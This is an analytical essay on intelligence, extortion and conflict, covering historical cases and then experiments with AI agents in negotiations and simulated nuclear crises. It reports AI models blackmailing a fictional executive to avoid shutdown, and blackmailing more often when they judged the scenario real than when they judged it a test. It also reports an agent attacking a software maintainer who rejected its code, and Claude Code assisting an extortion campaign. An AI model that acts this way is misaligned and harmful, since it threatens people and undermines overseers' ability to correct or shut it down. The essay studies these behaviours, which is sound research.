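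Refusal doesn't always protect a target, even when extortionists know about it. According to Shortland, terrorists often torture or kill hostages whose governments refuse to negotiate, in order to frighten other governments that might pay. The terrorists therefore gain from threatening a known refuser, unlike the extortionist in the simple theory. With ransomware, the benefits of refusing can be delayed. Meurs and his colleagues cite estimates by the analysis company Chainalysis that worldwide payments fell from $766 million in 2021 to $457 million in 2022 because victims had become less willing to pay, not because there were fewer attacks.

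### AI systems that help criminals, and some that blackmail

AI can do the research that extortionists would otherwise have to do themselves. In *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* (August 2025), Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote threatening notes tailored to each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

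Anthropic didn't say how many victims paid, and nobody knows what the criminal would have demanded without Claude. The larger effect may be on the number of threats. In the earlier example, an informed attacker threatened the firm that had little to lose only when threats were easy to prepare. If an AI agent can read a small clinic's accounts in minutes, the clinic may become worth extorting.

In that case a person chose to extort and the model helped. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, tested whether models would blackmail someone on their own initiative. Each model managed email for a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.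 Models resorted to blackmail much less often when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with their goal.

The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use. Some models may also have treated the situation as a game. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it stated it thought the scenario was real, compared with 7% when it stated it was in a test. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way, but it was also better at recognising tests.

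The experiment shows that a model can turn a fact about someone into a threat without being asked to. It doesn't measure how much the danger increases with better modelling, because the researchers didn't vary how well the models knew the executive. Without embarrassing information, a model would have had nothing to threaten him with, but a model that understood him better might have realised that he would refuse.

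In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking him. By Shambaugh's account, it had researched his past contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. The article put pressure on him, but this wasn't extortion as defined here, because the agent made no threat before publishing. It is unclear how far the person running the agent had encouraged such behaviour. The research made the attack more personal, but Shambaugh still didn't accept the code.

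## Historical cases of intelligence about an adversary

Governments learn about their adversaries by decoding telegrams, recruiting spies and photographing missile sites. Once government archives open, they often show what each side knew, which the records of strikes and lawsuits rarely do. Historians still disagree about how much that knowledge mattered in most of the cases below.

| Case | Who learned or believed what | Was it accurate? | What happened next |
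|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1961 | The United States learned that the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles | Nearly | American fears eased |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Britain and the United States heard that Soviet officials feared a nuclear attack | Disputed | No war, and perhaps a milder American policy |
| Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22 | The United States learned the smallest fleet Japan would accept | Yes | Japan conceded |
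| Zimmermann telegram, 1917 | Britain, then the United States, learned of a German offer to Mexico | Yes | The United States entered the First World War |
| German forecasts before 1914 | Germany expected Russia to be far stronger by 1917 | Partly | Germany risked war in 1914 |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel expected an Iraqi reactor to lead to a bomb | Disputed | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iraq, 2003 | The United States believed that Iraq had banned weapons | No | The United States invaded |
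| Ukraine, 2022 | The United States and Britain learned that Russia planned to invade | Yes | Russia invaded anyway |

### A missile gap and a war scare

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. A CIA history (1975) traces the controversy to a 1957 estimate that the Soviet programme had very high priority and might already be a crash effort. A later estimate projected 140–200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

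When that date came, the official figure was down to 50–100 launchers. A memo published by the State Department shows that views within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. In September 1961 the agencies cut their joint estimate to 10–25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret document the State Department later published. They thought they now had good coverage of more than half the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. Air Force intelligence disagreed and still expected 250 launchers by mid-1963. Historians now put the real number in 1961 below ten, so even the new estimate was too high.

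Satellite photographs are the best-known source of the correction. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence in the early Cold War. The CIA's history also credits spies and intercepted communications.

The new estimate was reassuring because it concerned what the Soviet Union could do. The agencies judged that Soviet intercontinental missiles threatened a number of American cities but posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. The United States could therefore expect to have enough weapons left to retaliate after a Soviet first strike, and had less reason to strike first in a crisis like the one then under way over Berlin.

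However, Soviet leaders had encouraged the world to think they had a large missile force, and for several years this brought them some of the influence of a real one. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior American defence official, exposed the bluff by announcing that the United States was well ahead. Many historians count the exposed weakness among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. The same American estimate had credited the Soviet Union with 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet territory and much of the United States from Cuba. The knowledge that calmed the United States may thus have helped to cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, because the Soviet Union reacted to losing its bluff.

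In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the step from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, reported that Soviet officials suspected the exercise might be cover for a real attack. According to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, Margaret Thatcher told her ministers to consider how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would overreact. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) says that the CIA's leaders dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda for more than a year, but that the episode had good consequences because of how President Reagan responded.

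Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were paranoid about an attack and that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. But his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied in 1988 that Gordievsky's reports had changed policy, according to an official history released by the National Security Archive. McFarlane said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. By that account, Reagan would have given his conciliatory speech of January 1984 anyway.

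According to the same official history, Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned during the exercise that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on heightened alert. He advised his commander to wait rather than put American aircraft on alert too. The following month he saw a report that another Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. If he had known this earlier, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." He also learned from Gordievsky's later reports that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from the level of alert that NATO was simulating.

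If Perroots had known more about the Soviet preparations, he might therefore have raised the American alert, which Soviet analysts could have taken as confirmation of their fears. If he had also known that the Soviets were preparing out of fear, he would have had a reason not to raise it. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, called his decision not to raise the alert "fortuitous if ill-informed".

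The Board thought the Soviet fear was probably genuine. In its report, as the National Security Archive (2015) stresses, it said the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), argues that there was no such danger. Most accounts of a near-war go back to Gordievsky, who didn't know about the air force alert. Miles used archives from the Soviet Union's allies and found little sign of alarm:

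- Czechoslovak and East German military intelligence described the exercise as a rehearsal by command staffs.
- An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported that NATO was not preparing for war.
- A Soviet general staff officer recalled that his side listened to NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise an order to fire.
- The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons.
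- The Soviet leadership's next full meeting dealt only with domestic matters.

The KGB also required its foreign stations to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it, so Gordievsky may have seen rumours that nobody in Moscow took seriously. Many Soviet records are still closed, and the National Security Archive maintains that the wider war scare raised the risk of miscalculation. But it accepts that there is no evidence that the Soviets were about to launch, and Miles's findings make it unlikely that the exercise itself nearly caused a war. If Miles is right, the Warsaw Pact's accurate knowledge of NATO probably did more to keep the peace that week than any other intelligence.

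### Two sets of decoded telegrams

At the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed limiting Japan's battleship tonnage to 60% of the American total. Japan asked for 70%. A small American codebreaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They were to accept 65% if necessary, and 60% only as a last resort and in return for limits on new fortifications in the Pacific.

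The American delegation held firm, and in December Japan accepted 60% with the limits on fortifications. The United States had learned Japan's reservation value, as if the seller in the earlier holiday example had seen the buyer's limit. This knowledge made holding out safer and affected where in the bargaining range the deal fell. Without the telegrams, the delegation might have settled for 65% to avoid a breakdown.

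It might also have got 60% without them. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, already believed that Japan could not win a naval arms race against the United States. A one-sided advantage can also lose its value in later negotiations. After the American government closed his bureau, Yardley, short of money, revealed the operation in a 1931 book. The book sold well in Japan and helped Japanese opponents of naval limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, though it had much larger reasons, including its expansion in China.

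A different decoded telegram had helped to widen the First World War four years before the conference opened. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, instructed his envoy in Mexico to propose an alliance if the United States entered the war against Germany. Germany would support Mexico in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The message travelled partly over an American diplomatic cable that Germany had permission to use, and British codebreakers were secretly reading the cable's traffic.

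Britain wanted the United States as an ally, so it had good reason to share the Zimmermann telegram. It first obtained a second copy in Mexico, which let it hide how it had got the message. The Americans received the text in late February and published it on 1 March. Many suspected a forgery until Zimmermann confirmed two days later that it was real. The United States declared war on 6 April.

Both sets of telegrams accurately showed another government's instructions. The Japanese telegrams revealed what Japan would accept during a negotiation that both sides wanted to succeed. The Zimmermann telegram revealed what Germany might do to the United States, but Britain chose when to disclose it and stood to gain if the Americans fought. An agent can therefore get accurate information about a rival from a third party that wants the two to fight.

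The Zimmermann telegram's effect on the American decision to go to war is uncertain. Germany had begun sinking merchant ships without warning on 1 February 1917, and the United States had broken off relations before the telegram became public. In her popular 1958 history, Barbara Tuchman presented the telegram as what finally moved Americans to war, while the historian Thomas Boghardt argued in 2012 that it had much less effect on public opinion. Germany's offer to Mexico was conditional on the United States entering the war, so it was stronger evidence of German hostility than of any plan to attack the United States first.

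### Forecasts of a stronger rival

Before the First World War, German leaders watched Russia expand its army and use French loans to build railways towards its western border. They expected both programmes to be largely complete by 1917. Russia would then be able to mobilise much faster, which threatened the German plan to defeat France before turning east.

The German Secretary of State, Jagow, expressed this fear in a letter of 18 July 1914. He argued that Russia was not yet ready to fight, but that in a few years it would crush Germany with the number of its soldiers. Jagow later recalled that the German army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him that spring to bring about a war before Russia was ready.

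This looks like the two-period example above, in which A attacks because it correctly foresees its own decline. But historians have argued for a century about how much the forecasts contributed to the war. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders used the crisis of 1914 to start a war for dominance in Europe, and that they thought they had to act before their chances got worse. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility across several governments that misread one another. Others think German leaders hoped for a diplomatic victory and accepted the risk of a large war because it seemed better to fight now than later.

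The documents fit the last view fairly well. Jagow wrote in his letter that he didn't want a preventive war, but that Germany must not run away from a fight if one came. Moltke had called for war "the sooner the better" in December 1912, but Germany did not attack then. The forecasts probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, but it was the assassination in Sarajevo that started the crisis. The evidence is uneven, since some of the frankest statements come from recollections written after Germany had lost.

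The forecasts may also have been wrong. Russia was growing stronger, but nobody can know whether it would have finished its programmes on time or used its strength against Germany. The generals who made the forecasts also wanted a larger army and could use Russian growth as an argument for one.

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in June 1981 was a much more limited response to the same kind of forecast. France was building the reactor for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's government expected it to produce material for nuclear weapons and wanted to bomb it before it was fuelled, because a later attack could spread radioactive material over the city. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in one raid. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate.

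Israel was right about where the reactor was and when it would be ready. It is harder to establish what Iraq would have done with it. French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited it, so Iraq could not easily have diverted material in secret. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but by her account, ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

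Schram points out that Syria knew from the raid that Israel might bomb a reactor, yet secretly built one anyway. Israel discovered the reactor and destroyed it in 2007. According to Schram, Israel first disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack that Syria probably hadn't known was possible. Israel said nothing publicly about this second raid for over a decade, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. In both cases, Israel's intelligence led it to use force, but only in a single raid and not a war.

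### A false certainty and an ignored warning

The United States gave Iraq's weapons programmes as its official reason for invading in 2003. Both sides had misjudged each other. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in the 1990s and had no active nuclear programme.

Saddam Hussein encouraged the American mistake by trying to keep Iran afraid of him and inspectors away from his other weapons. Schram adds that Saddam may have expected only limited strikes in response. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1998, the United States bombed weapons sites for four days and then stopped.

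This doesn't explain why Saddam held out once invasion was plainly coming. David Lake, in a post on the Duck of Minerva, says bargaining theory can't explain that either, or why the Bush administration was certain of something the Clinton administration had not believed. A reader replied that Saddam did largely give in to inspectors in the last month or two. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no banned weapons, but they hadn't finished when the invasion began. By then, new evidence had little effect on leaders who already took any failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

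From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, and predicted details of how, when and where. They published much of their intelligence, and commercial satellite images let anyone see the Russian troops massing. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, as they had warned.

Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia didn't try to hide that it might attack. Erik Gartzke and Bryan Early explained in 360info after the invasion that Russian officials had used the build-up to make demands of NATO, so many observers thought Putin was bluffing. Satellites could show how many troops there were, but not what he meant to do with them. The two political scientists had made the same distinction in Good Authority that January, suggesting that Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise.

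Some governments that doubted the warnings of a Russian invasion of Ukraine had good reasons. France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected an invasion to damage Russia so much that it would choose another option. French intelligence was right about the damage but wrongly assumed that Putin foresaw it too. By most accounts, he expected Ukraine to collapse within days.

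The American warnings described Putin's own plans, which he already knew. For the war to be prevented, he would have needed a more accurate picture of Ukraine, as Russia's leaders had needed of Japan in 1904. Ukraine could say that it would fight hard, but a weaker country would have said the same.

The intelligence didn't stop Russia's invasion, but it made the attack less successful. Gartzke and Early credit the warnings with forcing Russian commanders to adjust their plans, and say some observers credit the images with speeding up the international response. American intelligence also helped Ukrainian forces find Russian columns.

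### Satellites and disputes from 1950 to 2010

In *Spying from Space* (2021), Gartzke and Early had earlier compared which countries had reconnaissance satellites from 1950 to 2010 with a record of military disputes between states. Countries with satellites were less likely to be the target of a major attack. In their summary for the Lowy Institute, they say this holds after accounting for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

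They explain the result by the fact that satellite surveillance is open. A country can arrest a spy or close a hole in its computer security once it discovers them, so spies keep their findings secret. A government that learns of a rival's weakness this way may be tempted to use it in an attack before the rival can fix it. But a country can't easily hide an army from satellites, or destroy them without risking war. Everyone knows who is watching, so an attacker knows it has probably lost the advantage of surprise. The country with satellites also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

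Satellites also help an attacker find targets. Gartzke and Early argue that this seldom leads to war because the advantage is public and lasting, so a weaker rival can see it and make concessions. Both sides have nearly common knowledge of who can see what. If Gartzke and Early are right, satellites might sometimes prevent a war but leave the country that lacks them with a worse deal.

Their accounts for general readers say that the difference is statistically significant but not how large it is, so they don't show whether satellites prevent a few attacks or many. The effect of satellites is also hard to separate from the effect of everything else their owners have. The first three countries with reconnaissance satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons when they launched them, and few countries attack a nuclear power, whether or not it has satellites.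 A stronger test would compare otherwise similar countries just before and after they gained access to satellite images. Gartzke and Early report some evidence that commercial images, widely available since about 2000, also reduce attacks, but they call this test limited because their data end in 2010.

The invasion of Ukraine fits the theory badly in one respect, though one case doesn't refute a claim about averages. Ukraine had American intelligence, commercial satellite images and, from January 2022, a satellite of its own, but still suffered one of the largest attacks since 1945. Losing surprise deters an attacker only if the attacker thinks it needs surprise to win.

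*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of attacks like Israel's on Osirak. It examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either when the two had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, or when the state building the facilities was highly autocratic. A forecast that a rival would gain a nuclear weapon mattered much more when there were other reasons to fear the rival. This is roughly what one would expect if states weigh what they know of a rival's future strength together with what they know of its aims.

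### The crises that nobody records

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied attacks that governments considered but never made, which most researchers can't do. In 1963 and 1964, for instance, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided not to. Historians who looked only at raids that took place would conclude that governments usually attack when they foresee a rival's bomb.

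Intelligence that prevents a crisis leaves even less evidence. A government that learns its rival is too strong may quietly drop a claim, which leaves historians no crisis to write about. Suppose good intelligence settles 40 of 50 disputes before they become crises, and 5 of the other 10 end in war. A historian who studies only the crises will find that well-informed governments fought in half of them, although they fought in only a tenth of all their disputes.

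The same problem affects what we know about how states respond to decline. Germany before 1914 is famous because a world war followed. Around 1900, British leaders could see that the United States was overtaking their country, and they gave way in disputes over Venezuela and Alaska instead of fighting. This case gets far less attention in discussions of preventive war. It is also hard to say whether they gave way because they expected the United States to be friendly, because Canada was impossible to defend, or because they worried more about Germany.

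A second bias arises because governments direct their spies and satellites at the rivals they already fear. Imagine 100 pairs of rival states, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are calm. Without intelligence, a dangerous pair has a 50% chance of war and a calm pair has a 5% chance. Intelligence halves the risk in both cases, but governments gather it in 18 of the dangerous pairs and only 8 of the calm ones.

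| | Pairs | Expected wars | Share that fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With intelligence | 26 | 4.7 | 18% |
| Without intelligence | 74 | 4.6 | 6% |

A simple comparison would suggest that intelligence triples the risk of war, even though it halves the risk. Controlling for existing rivalries, as Gartzke and Early do, reduces this bias but can't remove it if governments also respond to warning signs that no dataset records.

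Secrecy distorts the record in other ways. A government that uses a decoded telegram to win better terms has good reason never to mention it, since the other side would change its codes. The story of the naval conference is public because Yardley needed money. The archives that open may belong to only one side. Miles points out that historians who relied on Western documents about Able Archer tended to find a near-disaster, while those who used Eastern ones did not. He adds that there are so few nuclear episodes of this kind that a new interpretation of one can change how people see all of them.

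Cases like these are still useful for showing how knowledge affects a decision. Tokyo's telegram states Japan's limit, and the final terms match it. Perroots described how another report might have changed his advice. Jagow connected Russia's growth to the risk he was willing to take. Such documents can show that a mechanism is possible among real governments, and sometimes that it operated in a particular crisis. They are weaker evidence that the outcome would have been different without that mechanism, as the arguments over the conference and the Zimmermann telegram show.

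We can't tell from these historical cases how often each mechanism occurs. Counting the wars in the table at the start would be meaningless, because people remember most of these cases for how they ended. To estimate how often better knowledge prevents a fight, we would have to run the same crisis many times and change only what one side knows about the other.

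## Experiments with AI agents in negotiations and crises

Researchers can run the same dispute between AI agents many times, control exactly what each side knows, and count the failures. So far they have mostly done this to compare AI models or training methods, and have seldom varied only how accurately one agent models another. The experiments therefore show how well current agents model each other and how they behave in a conflict, but give only indirect evidence on whether better modelling would reduce conflict.

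### Agreements that waste value

In *Mind or Message?*, pairs of language-model agents held 160 negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each agent had a private table of the points it would get for each possible term. Some issues mattered much more to one agent than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. On one issue, both agents wanted the same term.

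The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but their deals lost an average of 20.5% of the available joint value. On the issue where both sides wanted the same term, they failed to choose it in 76.6% of deals. Counting only failed negotiations would miss most of this loss.

The researchers compared these deals with contracts picked at random from all those both sides would have accepted. A random contract would have lost 24.1% of the joint value and missed the shared interest 75.2% of the time. The agents therefore did slightly better than chance overall, but no better than chance at noticing that they wanted the same thing.

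Dishonesty explains little of the loss. The researchers told the agents to describe their priorities truthfully in some negotiations and allowed them to lie in others. Pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value and pairs allowed to lie lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But an honest agent may still leave out what its partner most needs to know.

The agents also seem to have modelled each other poorly. The researchers asked one model to read each finished transcript from a negotiator's position and infer what the partner wanted. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept was off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, enough to make an agent misjudge whether any deal is possible. The model was also almost as confident when it was wrong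 as when it was right, so an agent like it could not rely on its confidence to identify bad estimates.

The model's inferences depended partly on the interests of the role it was given. The researchers gave it the same transcripts twice, each time as an outsider with its own stake in similar deals. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its role's priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when they were opposed. If it had relied only on the transcripts, its answers would have been the same both times. For example, it would be more likely to notice that a job candidate wants to work from home if its own role put working from home first than if its role put a high salary first.

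An agent that projects its own priorities onto its partners will seem good at modelling those that resemble it, but do worse with others. It will also miss useful trades. If an employer's agent assumes that a candidate cares as much about salary as the employer does, it won't discover that the candidate would accept less money to work from home. But projection doesn't easily explain why the agents missed their shared interest, because an agent that assumed its partner wanted the same term it did would have been right. They may instead have assumed that their interests were opposed, as people often do in negotiations.

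All these inferences came from a single reader model. The paper doesn't name the models it tested, so we can't tell how current they were.

Pairs with more accurate models of each other did better on two measures, as we would expect if better modelling reduced waste. The more accurate half of the pairs lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the less accurate half, and captured the shared interest in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8%. These differences are only correlations, because the researchers measured accuracy after the negotiations. Even the more accurate pairs probably understood each other fairly poorly, so the comparison doesn't show what very good modelling would do.

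More capable models waste less in some negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining with private information. In theory, rational agents in this game agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. But they may also be better at arithmetic or planning, so these results may not come from better modelling of the other side. The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of Opus and Haiku.

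### Training an agent to model its counterpart

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* comes closer to changing modelling skill itself. In it, Microsoft researchers trained the same small model on two kinds of example, both produced by GPT-5.2. One kind contained only a negotiator's moves, and the other also included the negotiator's guess about what its counterpart wanted and its prediction of how the counterpart would respond. The table gives the trained agent's average score, from 0 to 1.

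| Game | Untrained | Trained on moves only | Trained on moves and reasoning about the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Haggling over a second-hand item | 0.295 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Reasoning about the counterpart helped in every game, but only after training. When the researchers told the untrained model to write out its guesses about the counterpart, its average score fell to 0.353.

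Training raised the model's accuracy at predicting the counterpart's next move by roughly 30 percentage points, from about 54%, and versions that predicted better also tended to score higher. Accuracy at inferring the counterpart's preferences started at 62%, rose less, and had little relationship with the score. Knowing what a counterpart wants may not help an agent much if it can't predict how the counterpart will react to an offer.

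The paper reports only the trained agent's score, so it doesn't show whether joint value rose. In the haggling game, the two sides' scores add up to 1 whenever they agree on a price within the bargaining range, so the agent can raise its score only by closing more deals or taking some of its counterpart's share. This game accounts for nearly 60% of what the agent gained from learning to reason about its counterpart. In the other three games, both sides could have gained, or the trained agent could just have taken a larger share.

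The researchers also trained the model by rewarding it for its own results, without teaching it to reason explicitly about the counterpart. An example from the haggling game shows how this training can transfer value from one side to the other without creating more. A seller listed an item at $275, and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275, while the trained model opened at $150 and paid $190. The sale went through both times, but the seller received $85 less from the trained model.

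This training had mixed effects on disagreement. When dividing books, hats and balls, the trained agent failed to reach a deal 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a version trained only on examples. In a game about scheduling meetings, it arranged a meeting 74% of the time, compared with 92% for a version trained on a different game. It had learned to turn down times that suited its owner badly. Under the scoring rules, the owner's worst available time was worth no more than no meeting, so refusing it didn't lower the owner's score, but the other person lost a meeting they wanted.

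Training can also make an agent harder to model. In a game about buying goods, the untrained buyer revealed its budget or the most it would pay in 62% of its opening messages. After being trained to improve its own results, it almost never did. If both owners train their agents this way, each agent may get better at interpreting clues while the other reveals fewer.

### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

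A failed negotiation in these experiments leaves both agents with nothing, but neither can attack the other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 21 crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. Every turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its rival's credibility.
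2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at the same time. The side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see, with 0 for returning to the starting position, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Eight further options, with negative numbers, ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender.

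| Model | Average forecast error | Usual direction of error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Almost none | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Expected too little escalation | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Expected too much escalation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins leave out the three games in which a model played itself.

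Payne calls the forecasts generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. The conventional options all lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 85 points could mean expecting a diplomatic protest and facing an invasion. Among the nuclear options, the same error would usually be less than one step. Payne also counts a forecast as exact if it is off by 50 points or less, which would include a model expecting military exercises and facing a full-scale assault.

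Claude forecast best and won the most games, but with only three models we can't separate the effect of forecasting from everything else that differs between them.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. To know whether these actions deterred rivals, we would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated after milder ones.

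The design probably explains much of this. Victory depended on territory, so a player that conceded lost ground and got little in return. Players were told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A nuclear exchange destroyed forces on both sides, but the side ahead on territory still won. The players therefore had little reason to avoid escalation, and there were few, if any, settlements that both would prefer to fighting. The results show that these models will escalate when the rules and instructions favour it, but they don't show that the models would reject a good settlement.

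### Restraint and credibility

Payne's conclusion most relevant to the dangers of modelling is that rivals attacked GPT-5.2 more because they correctly expected it to show restraint. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back. In one game, Claude observed that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly bluffed and then backed down, and took this as a reason to push harder. The theory of threats would predict this, because learning that a target gives in makes it worth threatening.

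The evidence for this is mostly in what the models wrote. Under these rules, a restrained player loses territory whether or not its rival expects the restraint, so GPT-5.2's defeats don't show that its rivals won because they predicted this. Payne also points out that rivals rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" 51% of the time, more than any other model's. But that figure covers all its games, and in those without a deadline, where it was restrained, the figure was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%. A better test would hide GPT-5.2's record from some rivals and compare how they treated it with how the others did.

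Payne also claims that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. He bases this on the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear-level action | Length of game | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | A rising power challenges a declining one |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | Allies test a leader's resolve |
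| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | A race for scarce minerals |

These games don't support the claim that credibility made conflict faster. The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first. One of the two pairs with high credibility played for the full 40 turns, and its only nuclear-level actions were announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each pair also faced a different scenario, so even a clear pattern could have come from the scenarios. The Claude game shows that credible threats don't guarantee restraint, but one game can't show that credibility sped up the conflict.

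### Foreseeing decline

Payne found preventive reasoning in every game that put a rising power against a declining one. Playing an aggressor in decline, Claude wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". Models playing rising powers also hurried, on the grounds that "this opportunity may not come again".

In the bargaining theory of preventive war, however, only the declining side has a reason to hurry, while a rising side does better to wait. The models that played rising powers probably hurried because their instructions told them to. Claude said the scenario "explicitly states" the line about the opportunity. In the rules Payne describes, fighting wears down both sides' forces, but nothing makes either side stronger over time. The models were therefore responding to a story about shifting power rather than to a real shift they had forecast. They readily adopted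 preventive reasoning when the story suggested it, which could matter if someone gave a real agent a similar briefing. But we can't tell from these games whether a more accurate forecast of a rival's growth would make an agent more likely to attack.

### Misreadings near a deadline

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its games without one. After many turns in which it held back, its rivals often failed to predict the change.

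In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on what turned out to be the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, which a random accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In a third game, Gemini wrote that its rival's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

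GPT-5.2's restraint was good evidence of how it would act while it still had time to recover, but poor evidence once restraint meant certain defeat. An agent that predicts a rival's actions by extrapolating from past behaviour can therefore fail when the rival's incentives change.

A better forecast might not have prevented the escalation, though. If Claude had expected a nuclear threat on turn 11, its best reply under these rules might have been to escalate further. It might then have won, but the crisis would have been no less violent. The games with deadlines also had more extreme stories, such as an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. He also describes the same average forecast errors in one place as covering games without a deadline and in another as covering all games, so they can't show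 how much accuracy fell as deadlines approached.

The simulation also contained a more familiar kind of private information. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their rivals, but none did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

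Payne compares this to people's tendency to blame others' behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances. But a rational rival might also have ignored an explanation, because a side that had escalated on purpose would offer the same excuse. Real AI agents could do better if they could prove what they had decided, for instance with a tamper-proof record that an agent had ordered a milder action.

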